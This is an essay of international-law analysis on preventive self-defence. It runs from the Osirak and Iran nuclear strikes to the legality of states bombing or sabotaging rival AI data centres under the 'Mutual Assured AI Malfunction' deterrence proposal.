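The 2004 panel accepted that a threatened state may use force if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. It then considered a threat that is real but not imminent, giving the example of a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent.

The panel said that a government with good arguments and evidence for preventive force should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise it. If the Council refuses, the panel argued, there will be "by definition, time to pursue other strategies", such as negotiation, deterrence and containment. The panel thought the risk to global order was too great to let states decide alone: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." It opposed any rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51.

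The panel's members were not speaking for governments, so the report is not itself evidence of *opinio juris*. The argument also has a gap, because there may be plenty of time for diplomacy but very little for an effective strike, for example when a state is moving its centrifuges underground. The panel would presumably reply that deterrence still works after the chance to bomb has gone. Israel does not trust deterrence against Iran, and no Security Council resolution could settle whether Israel or the panel is right.

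Since then, states that allow anticipatory self-defence have mostly disagreed about what "imminent" means. Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal*, gives the strict reading, which requires that the enemy has prepared its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. He cites Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967 as lawful under this test. On the looser reading, a state may act in the last window of opportunity, even if the attack is some way off. Israel, Britain and Australia have advanced this interpretation, according to *Aggression, Plain and Simple*. Deeks adds that Japan has considered striking North Korea first if it had strong evidence of a planned missile attack. In 2012 even Russia suggested that it might strike missile-defence sites in Poland, but it did not explain what threat would justify this.

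There is some evidence of a looser reading of "imminent", mainly among the United States and its allies, but it does not amount to acceptance of preventive self-defence. Under the last-window reading, a state could destroy its neighbour's missiles today if the neighbour had decided to attack it next month and would hide the missiles tomorrow. Preventive self-defence would also let the state bomb a reactor when nobody had decided to attack anyone.

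Magi rejects the looser reading because its supporters count the gravity of a threat as part of its imminence, which blurs this difference. She has a point, since any nuclear threat is grave. States can preserve the difference only if they keep asking for evidence of a decision to attack. Marko Milanovic did so in 2026, telling Middle East Eye that no Iranian attack was imminent "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence".

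A weapon alone does not supply that evidence. The International Court said in its 1996 opinion that possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat of force only if the use a state has in mind would break the Charter. Karimi reasons that if possession is not automatically a threat, a programme that has not yet produced a weapon cannot by itself justify an attack.

It is also not yet established that the looser reading of "imminent" covers strikes on nuclear sites. Britain and Australia both accept that reading in general, but neither said that the strikes on Iran met it. Their statements of doctrine are evidence that they read "imminent" more broadly than Weller does. Their reluctance to apply that doctrine to Iran suggests that they had not extended it to a weapons programme, or were unwilling to say that they had.

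### What would show that the law had changed

The evidence for a looser reading of self-defence would be stronger if governments in several regions declared a particular strike lawful because it was the striking state's last chance to prevent an attack. They would need to explain why they thought that attack was coming. Support from countries that do not depend on the striking state would count most.

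Establishing a right of preventive self-defence would require much more. An attacker would have to claim openly that any state may destroy a hostile state's weapons programme before an attack is imminent, and a large and varied group of states would have to endorse that claim as law. A General Assembly resolution could record their agreement, if members' speeches showed that they were voting on the law and not just on the target.

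In 1981, Noel Dorr of Ireland raised the hardest test for states that accept such strikes as self-defence, which is whether they would still accept the rule if an adversary used it. If Iran bombed Israel's reactor at Dimona and cited the same right, governments that had accepted the strikes on Natanz would have to accept that attack too, or explain which legal difference made it unlawful. No government that supported the strikes on Iran is known to have said it would accept such an attack.

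## Applying the nuclear precedents to AI data centres

Any right to destroy a rival's dangerous programme could extend beyond nuclear sites. Some security analysts expect governments to threaten, and perhaps attack, the data centres where rivals train advanced AI. No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a rival from training advanced AI. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres during a war in March 2026, but Iran's stated complaint was Amazon's support for the American military.

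### The proposal to deter AI projects

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if a state tried to dominate others by being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. If every government expects this, each has a reason to hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other.

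"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states sabotage rivals' dangerous AI projects, escalating from covert cyberattacks to open ones and finally to physical attacks on data centres, which it says would probably be unnecessary. To limit the harm, it recommends that states build large AI data centres far from cities and not attack consumer AI services.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes the proposal's claim that states will deter each other in this way from its claim that they should. The first claim has some theoretical support. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a simple one-shot game between two rivals, though shared dangers could lead them to cooperate. But even if states behave as the model predicts, their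 actions could still be illegal.

Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to a legal argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage can be a justified act of self-defence. They also compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

The idea has reached mainstream defence circles. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, urges the United States to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at a wide variety of tasks. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the options Stokes discusses range from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. *Un ancien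 responsable de l'administration Obama*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of a preventive conflict over AI, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who give high estimates.

### Whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

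Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and finds that four are missing from AI and the other three are doubtful. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step obviously calls for a response. Outsiders may not be able to see a project or judge how dangerous it is. The paper also notes that governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as "beyond the pale".

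Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM as if it depended on retaliation, when it works by disabling the AI project itself. They also propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which each generation of AI systems builds the next.

Their reply may be sound as strategy, but it weakens the legal case. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack is at least responding to an armed attack, whereas a state acting under MAIM would strike before anyone had attacked it. By the reasoning of the International Court's 1996 opinion, threatening an unlawful strike is also unlawful, so a government could break the Charter just by making the threat.

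Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, doubt that such threats would work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argue that a government has little reason to give in, because stopping its programme would be about as bad for it as losing the programme to an attack. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar objection, that states will race whatever the risk if the winner takes everything.

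Two further RAND papers offer alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry and defences strong enough to withstand whatever a rival develops. These proposals matter legally because a state that could protect itself in these ways would struggle to show that a strike was necessary.

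### An example: bombing a data centre in peacetime

Suppose states A and B are at peace. A company is training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a large commercial data centre in B. A's government fears that the finished model will give B a decisive military advantage, so its aircraft destroy the data centre.

The raid is a use of force on B's territory, whoever owns the centre. B has not consented and the Security Council has not authorised the raid, so A has to rely on self-defence.

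#### Whether B has attacked

Training an AI model is computation inside a building and does nothing to another state. *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute paper by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considers China's development of AI and finds it "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, or even to a use of force. Calling a bid for dominance an "act of war" does not justify force in self-defence, because Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack and a shift in the balance of power is not one. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. After the Osirak raid, the United States said that another state's military capacity was not a sufficient basis for using force.

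A would have a much stronger case if B had already used AI to attack it. A cyberattack that opened a dam or crashed airliners could count as an armed attack, because its effects would resemble those of a bombing.

Hendrycks and Khoja also worry that a developer might lose control of a superintelligent system, which would endanger B's allies as well as its enemies. Self-defence fits this danger badly, since an accident is not an attack. A might instead plead necessity, a legal excuse separate from the necessity test in self-defence. It covers a state that breaks a rule because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The usual example is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked oil tanker, in 1967 to burn off its cargo, but that ship lay outside any state's territory. The International Law Commission does not allow the excuse for breaches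 of *jus cogens*, which most lawyers think includes the ban on force.

#### Whether an attack is imminent

On the strict reading of imminence, B must have decided to attack and prepared its forces. A company's training run is evidence of neither.

A has a stronger case under the last-window reading. Once training ends, B can copy the model to other sites, and A could not be sure that a raid would destroy every copy. If the model were superintelligent, A might then have no defence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". The possible scale of the harm is A's strongest argument, as it was Israel's against Iran.

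But the training run can lead to an attack only if it succeeds and produces a model as powerful as A fears. B's government would then have to take over what a company has built, turn it into working weapons and decide to use them. CNAS points out that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. Noel Dorr of Ireland objected to a similar chain of possibilities in the argument for the Osirak strike.

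A's evidence would probably also be weaker than Israel's was. In 1981 Israel and the IAEA could at least calculate how much plutonium the reactor might produce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose legal limits on the computing power used to train AI models, but acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

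A clear red line would not solve this problem. If A announced that it would strike any project in which AI systems did research unaided, B would know what to expect, but B's crossing the line would still not show that it had decided to attack.

#### Whether bombing is the only means

A also has to show that nothing milder would have worked. It could have negotiated with B, gone to the Security Council or restricted exports of AI chips. It might also have interfered with the project without using force. Corn and Jensen think that a state could corrupt a rival's training data (data poisoning) without this counting as a use of force. If such sabotage would have stopped the project, A did not need to bomb, although the sabotage could itself be an illegal intervention if A meant to coerce B over matters that B is entitled to decide.

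Bombing might not stop the project either. Developers save copies of a model during training, so B could load the latest copy onto computers elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that B could rebuild the centre, spread the work across several sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier training needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that B could not easily bury them. Brookings also considers data centres costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

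How long a strike would delay B depends on how much spare computing B has, which A would need to know before it struck. If B had only one centre large enough, destroying it could cause a long delay. If B had several, A would have to bomb them all or accept that its raid had achieved little. B might also respond as Iraq did after Osirak, by continuing in secret with more determination.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A could then truthfully say that milder sabotage was impossible, but it would still have to show that diplomacy had failed and that an attack was coming.

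#### Who has been injured

Suppose a company from state C owns the centre and customers in state D rent part of it. B is the main victim because the bombs fell on its territory, and it may defend itself even if it owns none of the computers.

C's legal position is weaker. In the *Oil Platforms* case, a mine had damaged an American-owned tanker flying another country's flag, and the International Court held that an attack on the ship was not in itself an attack on the United States. By the same reasoning, C has not suffered an armed attack just because one of its companies lost a building abroad. C can seek compensation on the company's behalf and help defend B if B asks.

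D's position is the least certain. SMEX warns that hospitals could lose patient records and make fatal mistakes with medicines. People might therefore die in D, which A never bombed, but it is unclear whether their deaths would make the raid a use of force against D as well.

The strikes on Amazon's data centres fit this analysis. An article in Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment started an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where the centres stood. Resolution 2817 likewise condemned Iran for attacking its neighbours' territory.

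### Changing one fact at a time

#### The centre runs military systems

If B's armed forces use the data centre in peacetime, A's legal case for striking it is barely stronger, because the Charter protects military sites as much as civilian ones. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on whether "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is genuinely serving military operations, but that test is for choosing targets in a war that has already begun.

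Military use would support a claim of self-defence only if the systems were helping to prepare or carry out an attack on A. If they were guiding missiles that B had already decided to launch, A could have good grounds to strike, even if the same building was also being used to train a commercial model.

#### The host is a small third state

Suppose instead that B is a small country hosting the centre for C, A's real rival. A's case is then weaker, because B has threatened nobody. B may also be easier to persuade than a great power, so A should first ask it to shut the project down.

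The United States and some other governments claim a right to use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. They have used this argument mainly to justify force against armed groups, and other states dispute it. Even if the argument is valid, it requires an actual or imminent attack, and a training run does not amount to one.

#### A war has begun

If A and B are already at war, the main question is whether the data centre is a military objective, and a commercial training run alone would not make it one.

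Other governments would probably react less strongly to a strike on a data centre during an existing war than to one in peacetime, as they did when Iraq bombed Bushehr and the US-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha. The attacking state might therefore claim that years of hacking by its target had already started a war. That argument would be weaker than the claim that a war with Iran was already under way, which at least involved missiles. According to Corn and Jensen, the vast majority of cyber operations probably fall below the threshold for a use of force.

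### How data centres differ from nuclear sites

Some differences between nuclear sites and data centres make a strike on a data centre harder to justify, and others remove objections that governments raised after the strikes on nuclear sites.

| Feature | Nuclear sites | AI data centres | Case against a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty promises | Iraq, Syria and Iran had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons | No comparable promise | Stronger |
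| Finding of breach | The IAEA's Board can make one | No body can make one | Stronger |
| Inspection system | A strike can damage it | None to damage | Weaker |
| Evidence of peaceful use | Inspectors can sometimes provide it | No inspectors to provide it | Weaker |
| Measuring the danger | Known quantities of uranium or plutonium | No agreed measure | Stronger |
| Radiation | A serious risk at a working reactor | None | Weaker |
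| Civilian services | Few at research and enrichment sites | Often many | Stronger |
| Moving the work | Slow and difficult | Possible if spare computing exists | Stronger |

The lack of safeguards on data centres has advantages for both sides, but on balance it probably hurts A more, because the state using force has to justify it. A would have no finding of non-compliance to cite, so it would have to persuade other governments with its own intelligence. B would have no inspectors to vouch for it, as the IAEA vouched for Iraq. In 1981 the Security Council also called the Osirak raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system, an objection that would not apply to a strike on a data centre.

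Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States have drafted a treaty that would place AI data centres under monitoring, which they compare to IAEA safeguards. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The monitoring would apply to data centres with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

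The draft also provides for "Protective Actions" against forbidden projects, relying on Article 51 of the UN Charter and citing the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The treaty's monitoring could give governments better evidence of a dangerous project, but the treaty could not create a new right to bomb one. It would not bind states that stayed out, and Article 103 gives members' Charter obligations priority over other treaties. A state that joined might consent in advance to strikes on its own territory, but that consent probably would not count if the state objected at the time of the strike. The strikes on Iran are a poor legal precedent because no government except the two attackers clearly accepted the legal grounds for them.

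Bombing a data centre would not release radiation, so other countries would have one less reason to object and the attacker would have one less reason to hurry. A reactor becomes more dangerous to bomb once it starts up, but a data centre is no more dangerous to bomb after a training run than before. The attacker's only deadline is the moment when the target state can copy the finished model, and that matters only if the model is as dangerous as the attacker fears.

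Many more states would also be exposed to attack, because many host large data centres while few have nuclear programmes that an enemy might want to bomb. Wildeford and Delaney assume that the United States is ahead in AI and that China has the motive to strike, while Stokes considers an American strike on China. If either government claimed a right to bomb the other's data centres, it would invite attacks on its own.

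The most practical objection to striking a data centre is that civilians use it. Osirak supplied nothing that Iraqi households depended on, whereas a commercial data centre may serve people in many countries. Moffet and Travers recall that a fire at one in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million webpages. Governments whose own citizens lost services in a strike would have grounds for protest that few governments had after Osirak.

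A centre that only trains models has no such customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise states to build AI data centres far from cities and to spare consumer services. If states did so, a strike would harm civilians less and be easier to defend as proportionate, but A would still need an armed attack to respond to.
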